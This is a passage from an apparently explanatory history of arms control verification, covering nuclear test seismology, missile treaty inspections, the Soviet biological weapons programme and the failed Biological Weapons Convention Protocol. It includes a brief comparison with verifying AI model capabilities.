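In this case the deal survived, because the United States kept observing the limit while accusing the Soviet Union of breaking it. The Senate, however, had never approved the treaty, and several senators gave the poor measurements as their reason. Under the treaty's original protocol, the two countries would have improved the measurements by exchanging geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area. But they were to exchange these only once the treaty was ratified, and the Senate would not ratify it until the measurements improved.

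### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists arranged seismic monitoring that the two governments had failed to arrange in a decade. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, a paper by Berger, Brune and other American and Soviet scientists, dates the first station in Kazakhstan to 9 July, only six weeks later. By November all three Soviet locations had working instruments. NRDC's costs for the first year were only $2.4 million, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

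The Soviet side could easily be generous because it was not testing. Mikhail Gorbachev had declared a moratorium in August 1985 and wanted the United States to join it. When the Americans arrived, Moscow had not decided whether they could keep recording after the moratorium ended. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC scientist who conceived the project, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the Soviets might not want Americans to measure their explosions precisely. Testing resumed in February 1987, and that June the two sides agreed to move the stations.

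In the United States, the government hindered the project. It would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site unless they also watched an American explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. They declined, and NRDC chose the sites without them. The administration also rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 official stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

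In September 1987, the scientists set off three small chemical explosions, of 9 to 20 tons, in a joint experiment in Kazakhstan to learn about the rock. Khalturin and colleagues report that the two 9-ton charges registered magnitudes of about 3.1, while the 20-ton charge blew out of the ground and registered only 2.7. The magnitude depends on how well the explosion is buried as well as on the size of the charge.

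*The Soviet-American Project*, a Russian history by Amramina and Pilipenko, credits the scientists with getting the official talks moving. That is probably too generous, since Gorbachev had his own reasons to open up and the US government had its own plan for measuring Soviet tests. But the project made it hard to keep claiming that Moscow would never accept foreign instruments near its test site. Some moderate members of Congress took it as a sign of change, and in August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year. The House dropped the measure before the US-Soviet summit in Iceland that autumn.

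### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into the second hole. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how fast the cable gets shorter. The engineers calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

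In August and September 1988, each country exploded a nuclear device at its own site while scientists from the other measured it. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the first test. According to newspaper accounts cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the American device at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been a violation, while distant Soviet seismometers measured it at 140. American officials said the test was within the limit, and the figures are consistent with that. CORRTEX was claimed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 kilotons fits any yield between about 125 and 210. For years, however, the United States had refused to make the same allowance for measurement error when judging Soviet tests.

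The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX was no more accurate than good seismology once seismologists had calibrated their formulas on Soviet explosions of known yield. CORRTEX was also sensitive to small measurement errors. At a depth of about 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. It also cannot detect a secret test, because someone has to install the cable beforehand.

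Van der Vink and Paine say that was part of its appeal to officials who did not want a complete test ban. Both supported such a ban, and Paine worked for NRDC. Van der Vink had also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so that study and their account are not independent. The best evidence for their claim comes from an opponent of a ban, Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear arms control. He wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, since time spent on it would help hold off a ban. A dispute about verification may therefore really be about whether a government wants the agreement at all, in which case better instruments will not settle it.

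Neither side had to show the other how its warheads worked, because the cable used to measure the explosion sat in a separate hole and recorded only the shock wave. The visitors did have to know something about the layout, since the bomb's position inside its canister can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Moscow had also given the US government the yields of five earlier tests. The US refused to publish these or the yield of the joint Soviet test, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly had no objection. In 1989, however, a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A station in Norway had good recordings of four of them, and all four published yields agreed with the seismic readings to within 30 percent, though four is a small sample.

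After the experiment, the two governments finished new verification rules. The administration's 1990 report to Congress no longer called Soviet violations "likely", and in September the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) dates ratification to 11 December 1990 and credits it to the joint experiment's success. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, less than two months before ratification gave inspectors the right to measure its explosions.

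### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was easier to check in one respect, because it banned all ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so finding even one would reveal a violation. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, inspected the bases to confirm the lists, and watched each other destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each could also demand short-notice inspections of listed sites, with a yearly limit of 20 for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Foreign inspectors lived outside the gates of one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah, and checked what came out.

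The factory at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans could therefore X-ray large containers leaving the factory and have up to eight of them opened each year. At missile bases, they could measure neutrons from outside a container to distinguish the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted missile, which carried one. The owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before destroying a missile, and the host's escorts took any photographs. Each of these rules let an inspector answer one question without seeing the rest of the weapon. Washington had first proposed inspections at any suspicious site, but it backed away when Moscow began to agree, because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their plants.

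The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in August 2019 it left the treaty. Russia denied the charge and showed the missile's container to foreign officers, but nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. Even if inspections had continued at the old listed sites, they might have missed the new missile. American intelligence detected it anyway. The treaty failed because detection did not bring Russia back into compliance.

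New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base, they chose a missile and counted the objects on its nose, which the host could keep covered. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO sought its defeat in Ukraine. He promised to keep to the limits anyway. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) adds that the required data exchanges also stopped, though both governments said they were still observing the limits. For almost six years, from the halt in 2020 until the treaty expired, each side had to rely on satellites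 and spies, which are much better at counting missile silos than the warheads on each missile.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused. The day after it expired, Moscow said both sides saw the need for talks soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Six months later a source told the Moscow newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all, according to its article *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday", as Dave DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

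On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says the original statement, in 1985, helped make the INF Treaty possible two years later. The new pledge might help in the same way, but in 1985 the two governments were already negotiating about missiles.

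When New START expired, an American diplomat revived an old dispute by accusing China of conducting secret nuclear tests. Seismologists could easily settle such a charge if the explosions were large. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that stations outside the testing country could reliably monitor explosions above 10 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, it judged, a state might muffle a test in an underground cavity, which can make some of the seismic waves 70 times smaller. Seismic monitoring could therefore verify a limit of 150 kilotons, but could not fully verify a complete ban.

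### Yields and AI models

An explosion has one yield, whoever measures it. American and Soviet seismologists could disagree about how to convert seismic magnitude into kilotons, but a few explosions of known size were enough to settle that. An AI model's abilities are much less definite. Whether a model appears able to help a beginner make a pathogen depends on how testers word their requests, what tools they give the model, how many attempts they allow, and whether they first retrain it to stop refusing. A team that spends a month testing may find an ability that another team missed in an afternoon, even if both report their results honestly.

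Errors in AI testing favour a cheat, unlike errors in measuring nuclear tests. A seismic reading can be too high or too low, and the state that sets off the bomb has no control over which. A weak test of an AI model usually makes the model look less capable than it is, and whoever runs the test decides how thorough to be. A government could therefore get a reassuring score by testing lazily, and a rival who saw only the score could not tell. The score can also go out of date within weeks if the developer trains the model further. These problems are one reason why proposals for checkable AI agreements often rely on physical things such as chips.

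American and Chinese testers could still run something like the 1988 experiment, each applying their own methods to the same AI model and then comparing results. If they used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, neither country would have to let the other into a laboratory. They would learn whether one side's testers keep missing abilities that the other side's testers find. To learn why, they would have to show each other their methods, and sharing tests for cyberattack or pathogen abilities could give the other side the means to train a more dangerous model.

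## The 1972 ban on biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The decision surprised most people, and he asked for nothing in return. Within three years the Americans had destroyed their stocks and begun converting their laboratories to civilian work. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes the pressure on Nixon at home and abroad over American forces' use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. His government also thought biological weapons had little military use. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads hardly needed another means of mass killing, and it had some reason to stop cheap weapons of this kind from spreading to poorer countries. A Soviet official later called biological weapons the poor man's atom bomb, according to notes reprinted by Lawrence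 Livermore National Laboratory (2011).

Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty against them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then changed its position and negotiated the final text with the United States. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress, Leitenberg (2014) notes that the two superpowers removed on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft. Moscow did not accept on-site inspection in any arms treaty until 1986 or 1987, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

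The treaty allows defensive work, such as developing vaccines, so the same microbe in the same kind of building may be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent. A state that suspects another of cheating can take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could easily accept such a weak text because it had already given up everything the treaty required.

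### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the treaty, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, which had begun in 1928. The expansion was meant to apply new genetic engineering techniques. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that outwardly made medicines and vaccines. The Ministries of Defence, Health and Agriculture ran other parts of the programme.

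Leitenberg's slides (CISSM, 2013) count about 45 Biopreparat sites, five of them major, and 40 to 50 sites in the whole programme. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. The totals may differ because several of the factories were reserves, which would make weapons only if the government expected a major war.

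Each institute had a layered cover story. Local people were told that it did civilian research, which was true of about 15 percent of the work. Many employees were told that the secret part was defence against germ attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the institute was developing weapons. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. An inspector who interviewed 50 random employees would have had about a 70 percent chance of meeting none of the 30. Many of the others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

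The authorities also hid the treaty from their own scientists. *Pravda* reported that it had come into force but left out the articles that say what it forbids. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about it. Scientists at the military institutes knew of it, but their superiors assured them that the Americans were breaking it.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people began dying of anthrax in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Compound 19, a military microbiology institute, was just north of them. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. In 1988, Soviet doctors told American scientists that 79 people had fallen ill from eating the meat and 17 from touching it or the animals, and that 64 had died. The story was plausible because anthrax had long been present among the region's livestock and had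 killed some animals that spring.

American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons plant. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and veteran campaigner against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He was not convinced, and in 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence favoured the Soviet explanation. The same agencies were also accusing the Soviet Union's allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. That charge proved unsubstantiated, and it probably made the true charge about Sverdlovsk harder to believe.

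Meselson could not get permission to visit the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government was using to compensate their families. They checked the list against gravestones, hospital lists and local pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families, to learn where each victim had been in early April. After removing three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and adding one unidentified man, they counted 66 deaths. They also found 11 survivors.

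The researchers could place 66 of these 77 people on a map. Sixty of them had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The researchers worked out the date of the release from five victims who lived and worked elsewhere and had been in the strip only for army reserve classes, which began on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport showed that between then and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the line only on that Monday. Contaminated meat would not have caused deaths in a line that matched the wind. The anthrax had come from Compound 19, and people from the programme later revealed that it escaped because workers had failed to replace a filter.

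The death toll is still uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put it at about 105.

Even this careful study could not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because an institute may legally keep anthrax for vaccine research. Meselson and colleagues wrote that they still did not know what Compound 19 had been doing. They estimated that the amount released was small enough to be consistent with defensive research, though American weapons veterans ridiculed that estimate. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, provided the answer, saying that the compound had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

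### What the Kremlin knew

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, three years before Alibek defected to the United States. Pasechnik described the programme to British intelligence, and internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how Moscow reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans about Sverdlovsk and biological weapons. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal the next day.

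On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective and partly false account of the programme. When Alibek brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply to the protest, a deputy minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

Hoffman considers it unclear what part Gorbachev played in the programme before Zaikov's letter. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it to Western leaders. Those leaders and their senior officials raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success.

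### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were cheating too, and American agencies had given the officials reason to think so. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Moscow about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they added the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in 1971. It stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before Moscow approved the expansion.

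Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the programme in 2012. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their view that the American deception may have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax. But Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims may be right, since false intelligence can change what a weapons programme makes without being the reason it exists. Leitenberg adds that there is no mention of the deception in the surviving Central Committee papers, but this is weak evidence, because they date from 1986 to 1992 and the decision dates from 1971. The stronger evidence is that Soviet intelligence never found an American weapons programme in the following two decades, yet Moscow continued its own.

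A better explanation is that a few influential people wanted the programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives the main role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he knew the party would pay for weapons sooner than for medicines. According to a possibly apocryphal story, he said that if scientists offered the Central Committee ten drugs they would get nothing, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's biological programme since the 1950s.

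The armed forces as a whole were less keen. In the late 1960s some senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made the biological programme pointless, and the high command considered ending it. Nobody outside a small circle has ever learned what the new weapons were for. The aircraft meant to carry them could reach Europe and China but not the United States, apart from Alaska. Many of the scientists thought the target was China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Zilinskas suggests that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, may also have wanted a large military programme to appease colleagues who disliked his friendlier policy towards Washington.

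The earlier example treats a state as a single player, which is misleading here. The Soviet Union got a weapon of doubtful use, while Ovchinnikov's laboratories got money and Smirnov's directorate survived and grew. The people who gained most from cheating also controlled what the rest of the government knew about it.

The work was also easy to hide, since a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a bomb. But easy concealment and the lack of any penalty explain how the programme survived more than why it began. After Sverdlovsk, American officials formally raised the matter with Moscow six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were damaging the treaty. When Pasechnik gave Washington and London much better evidence, they asked to settle the matter quietly because Gorbachev was in trouble at home and they did not want to weaken him.

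Unlike the cheat in the earlier example, the Soviet Union also did not risk losing the other side's restraint. The United States had given up biological weapons before the treaty and had no wish to resume. A Soviet leader could therefore expect to keep most of the gain from cheating even if the West found out. Better detection would not have deterred him much without the threat of another punishment, such as the loss of trade or of other arms agreements.

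### Inspecting each other's laboratories

Under Western pressure, Gorbachev agreed to let American and British experts visit Biopreparat. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, in Russia and in the West, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). The first team went to four institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations that had given the Soviets time to clean up and rehearse their stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming that these were under quarantine. At Vector, senior officials contradicted technicians who had admitted to research on smallpox. At Pasechnik's old institute, the staff said that the specialised milling machines were for grinding salt.

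In December 1991 a Soviet team that included Alibek visited four American sites. They found derelict equipment from before 1969 and reported that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russia, was more candid at first. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told President Bush that the American accusations were true, and in April he decreed an end to the programme. More defectors said it was continuing. In September the United States, Britain and Russia signed a joint statement that began the Trilateral Process. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as commercial secrets were protected. According to Leitenberg, it also promised access to its military laboratories.

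The exchange of visits went as follows:

| Date | Hosts | Places | What the visitors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1992 | Russia | Pasechnik's former institute, now in St Petersburg | A Russian inquiry that let the foreign observers ask the questions, then found nothing wrong |
| October 1993 | Russia | Pokrov and Berdsk | Large production plants in hardened buildings and other signs of weapons work since 1975 |
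| January 1994 | Russia | Omutninsk and, again, Obolensk | Similar signs at Omutninsk; some dismantling at Obolensk |
| February 1994 | United States | Two Pfizer sites and a government animal disease laboratory | At one Pfizer site, the remains of a weapons plant from the 1940s |
| March 1994 | Britain | Evans Medical, Liverpool | A company that had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops |

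The Western teams learned a good deal, but found no proof that a determined sceptic had to accept. Everything they saw in Russia could have served a peaceful purpose, and they relied on the defectors' information to judge whether their hosts' explanations were true. A legal dispute also limited what they saw. Some of the suspect institutes shared their grounds with others, and Russia counted each one as a separate site, so the teams had to give up a visit elsewhere if they wanted to visit a neighbouring institute.

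Gorbachev's original invitation had been unconditional, but by late 1990 the Soviet side expected a return visit for each visit. Kelly believes that this made it easier for Soviet institute directors to accept foreigners and kept the process going. But Russia had many more suspect sites than the other two countries, so equal numbers of visits meant either leaving most of the Russian sites unvisited or sending Russians to Western sites that nobody seriously suspected.

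Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company. Still, Pfizer had to accept them so that American inspectors could see a plant in Siberia, and it gained nothing itself. The American drug industry remembered this when governments later tried to add inspections to the treaty. Evans Medical, which had help from British officials, handled its Russian visitors without much trouble, so poor preparation may have done more damage than inspection itself.

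The main dispute was over the Russian army's laboratories. In 1994 the Russian negotiators insisted on first settling detailed rules for any further visits, including a two-day limit and agreed definitions of a military biological facility. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past programmes, but Russia's account left out much of what they had expected. Western inspectors never entered the military sites. The last formal step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state did not answer.

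Leitenberg blames the Russian military for wrecking the process and Yeltsin for losing interest. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme but left them in their posts. Kelly blames all three governments, finding that none was determined enough to continue. By the mid-1990s the United States was pursuing other matters with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed.

### Paying for conversion

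Western funding secured some of the access that diplomats could not. Through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. It also helped fund a centre in Moscow that gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research. Institutes that had lost their military budgets had a strong reason to let the donors in. According to Leitenberg, American and European aid gave foreigners access to the former Biopreparat and agricultural institutes, and assurance that the institutes were now doing legitimate work. He reports in his slides that only about a dozen identified scientists went to work in Iran. None of them came from Biopreparat's four main institutes, and half were on short contracts.

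Kelly is more cautious about what this proves. The grants made scientists less likely to sell their skills, but they rarely revealed anything about the old programme and could not establish that Russia was complying with the treaty. Many of the directors who had run the illegal work still ran the institutes. At places such as Obolensk, the collapse of the Russian economy had done more than arms control to cause the shift to civilian work. Most of the aid programmes dealt with nuclear dangers, and biology was a small part of the effort, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*.

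This access depended on Russia's need for money, and it shrank as Russia recovered. Moscow let its main threat-reduction agreement with Washington expire in 2013 and left the science centre two years later. The army's three main biological laboratories had never taken part, and they were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014. At the time, the US government was still questioning Russia's compliance every year. After Yeltsin, Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

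### The regime or the treaty

The Soviet programme is the strongest case in the record for people who distrust agreements with authoritarian states. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, joined it and violated it for as long as the Soviet state existed. By Leitenberg's account, only four people at the top of the government knew everything about the programme in 1990, and the military lied to the rest. The American deception of 1969 to 1971 was also a secret and foolish operation by agencies that had not told their superiors. But it ended within months after an American official heard about it in a briefing and alerted the White House, while a Soviet scientist who wanted to expose the weapons programme had to flee the country.

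The same Soviet government kept other agreements, however. While it was hiding Biopreparat, it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles in front of American inspectors and, as far as seismologists could tell, roughly respected the limit on nuclear tests. Other countries could check both agreements, so Soviet compliance seems to have depended on the treaty as well as on the regime.

The Soviet programme does not show that every state would cheat on such a treaty. The United States and Britain were under the same unverified ban, and no evidence has emerged that they kept offensive programmes. But both had already decided they did not want the weapons, so the treaty never tested their honesty. By the end of the 1980s at least half a dozen other countries had decided to develop biological weapons, according to CISSM, which suggests that the Soviet Union was not the only state tempted.

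It is harder to say whether inspectors would have stopped the Soviet programme. In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss destroying its stocks of biological weapons, because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. This is good evidence that the prospect of inspection can change how a state that is violating a treaty behaves. But the plan was to keep the rest of the programme, and research continued. A state that can make the weapons quickly does not need to store them, and inspectors can find a stockpile much more easily than they can detect an intention to make weapons.

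Kelly, who later inspected Iraq's biological sites for the United Nations, doubted that any existing procedure could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. He thought only Russia could settle the question, by admitting everything it had done and was doing.

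## Attempts to add verification to the biological weapons ban

While Russia, Britain and the United States argued over visits to one another's laboratories, the treaty's members were trying to write inspection rules for all member countries. In September 1991 they asked a group of government experts, called VEREX, whether technical means could verify the ban. VEREX examined 21 measures, from reading scientific journals and studying satellite images to taking samples inside laboratories. It reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that several in combination could strengthen the treaty. A year later the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty, known as the Protocol.

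### What the Protocol would have required

About 55 states took part in the talks. After six years they had a 343-page draft with many competing wordings in brackets. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a shorter text with his own compromises.

Under Tóth's text, each state would have to declare its biodefence work, its vaccine plants and certain work with dangerous microbes. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) estimates that a typical developed country would have declared only tens of sites, without revealing any trade secrets. Inspectors would then visit a few randomly chosen declared sites to check whether the declarations were accurate. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, other states could ask about it in writing, then call a meeting and, as a last resort, request a visit.

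Under the Protocol, a state that suspected a violation could also demand a challenge investigation of a particular facility or of an area where people had fallen ill in suspicious circumstances. The treaty itself offers much less. Its members have promised to exchange yearly declarations as a confidence-building measure, but many send incomplete ones or none. The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged attack only if the state concerned invites him. If the Protocol had existed in 1979 and the Soviet Union had joined and obeyed it, foreign doctors could have gone to Sverdlovsk while the patients were still in hospital.

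The negotiators hoped that routine visits would make any government considering a weapons programme less sure it could keep the programme secret. They did not expect the visits to uncover a programme already under way.

### Why biology is hard to inspect

Inspectors can weigh a country's uranium to check that none is missing, but they can't account for bacteria this way because bacteria multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour will have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if the food lasts, so a state needs only a few frozen tubes until it expects a war. It would then grow the bacteria in much the same tanks that brewers use for yeast and drug companies use for vaccines. Workers in all these plants routinely sterilise the tanks between batches, which also removes most of the evidence of what the last batch contained.

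Chemical weapons are easier to control than biological ones, although they too have ingredients with civilian uses. Only a limited number of plants make those ingredients, and the plants need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. An undeclared plant of this kind is suspicious in itself. Inspectors have no equivalent clue for biological weapons, because almost any sizeable laboratory or fermentation plant could do some weapons work.

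Honest companies also have reasons to keep inspectors out. A competitor can tell from the size of a drug company's plant how large a market the company expects, and the layout may show how the company produces more cheaply than others.

Even a very good test would produce mostly false alarms, because weapons sites are so rare. Suppose the world has 10,000 legitimate sites that could make biological weapons and 5 that secretly do, and a test classifies both kinds correctly 95 percent of the time. On average, the test would flag 4.75 of the weapons sites and 500 of the legitimate ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged sites would be making weapons.

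Testing the flagged sites again, by another method, helps a great deal if the new method's mistakes have nothing to do with the old one's:

| Tests failed | Innocent sites | Guilty sites | Guilty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 4.75 | 1 percent |
| Two | 25 | 4.5 | 15 percent |
| Three | 1.25 | 4.3 | 77 percent |

In practice, satellite analysts and visiting inspectors would often be wrong about the same sites. The large fermenters and armed guards at a legitimate military vaccine laboratory, for example, would worry them both. The 95 percent figure is also optimistic for sites that are violating the ban, because their staff would prepare for inspections, as Biopreparat's staff did.

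As with nuclear tests, false alarms make honesty less worthwhile. In the earlier example, honesty is the better choice only if p, the chance of detection, is above 0.5 + 0.5f, where f is the chance of a false accusation that ends the deal. In a country with 1,000 legitimate sites, one round of tests would wrongly flag about 50. If other states treated every flag as a violation, f would be practically 1, and no value of p could make honesty the better choice. A flag must therefore only start an enquiry, and the Protocol's sequence of letter, meeting and visit was a sensible way to run one. But if inspectors visited every flagged site, they would see the secrets of about 100 legitimate sites for each site that was breaking the ban.

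### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001, the third day of the group's last scheduled session, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept Tóth's text, even with changes. His speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), is still the fullest official case against inspecting for biological weapons.

Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that the list changed all the time. The Protocol would have covered a small and, in his view, almost random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a few of those at random. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 50 and receives 5 visits a year. If a secret weapons site is no more likely than any other to be declared, its chance of a visit in any year is 1 in 2,000.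 Most visits would also have gone to the countries least likely to cheat, because those countries have most of the world's biotechnology.

American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information. If they were right, the problem was inherent in verifying a biological weapons ban, and no redrafting could have fixed it.

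Mahley thought the drawbacks, by contrast, were certain. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose from describing its work. Companies could close off rooms to protect their secrets, but doing so might look suspicious, and a competitor or hostile government could exploit the suspicion. Some delegations also wanted the Protocol to replace the Australia Group, an informal club of states that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The United States was not prepared to give up the group.

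### The replies

Graham Pearson, who had once directed Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory at Porton Down, thought the rejection a huge mistake. He and two other British academics argued that Washington had compared the Protocol with perfect verification when it should have compared it with the existing treaty. That treaty had no visits and left any investigation to the Security Council or to an invitation from the state concerned. They also disputed that the declared sites would be a random selection, because the negotiators had chosen the categories for their relevance to weapons work. This second point is a good answer to the figure of 1 in 2,000. A state could still have built its weapons laboratory at an undeclared site, but it would then have had to do without its best-equipped sites or explain why it hadn't declared them.

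Pearson and his co-authors also cite Mahley's own earlier statements against his position. In 1994 he told the members that the new measures should be mandatory and should include visits to facilities, and an American paper had proposed inspections at short notice. They write that the United States later often asked for weaker provisions. It therefore helped to weaken the text before rejecting it partly for being weak. Their count of working papers is less convincing. The United States submitted only 16 of the more than 450, but a delegation can object without writing a paper, and Mahley said he had been objecting since 1995.

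*A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that Australia accepted that nobody could verify compliance with the ban with certainty, but thought that the Protocol would make cheating harder and that its safeguards would protect companies. Brazil replied that no treaty was foolproof. The European Union did not share the American view that the Protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

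Much of this dispute depends on how badly the cheating state wants the weapon. In the earlier example, the chance of detection, p, had to exceed 0.5 because undetected cheating was worth 5. If a state values the forbidden weapon only slightly, so that undetected cheating is worth 3.2, a p of 0.1 is enough to deter it. The Protocol might well have deterred a government that was only half tempted, but it would have done little to stop one as determined as the Soviet Union, which was the kind Washington worried about.

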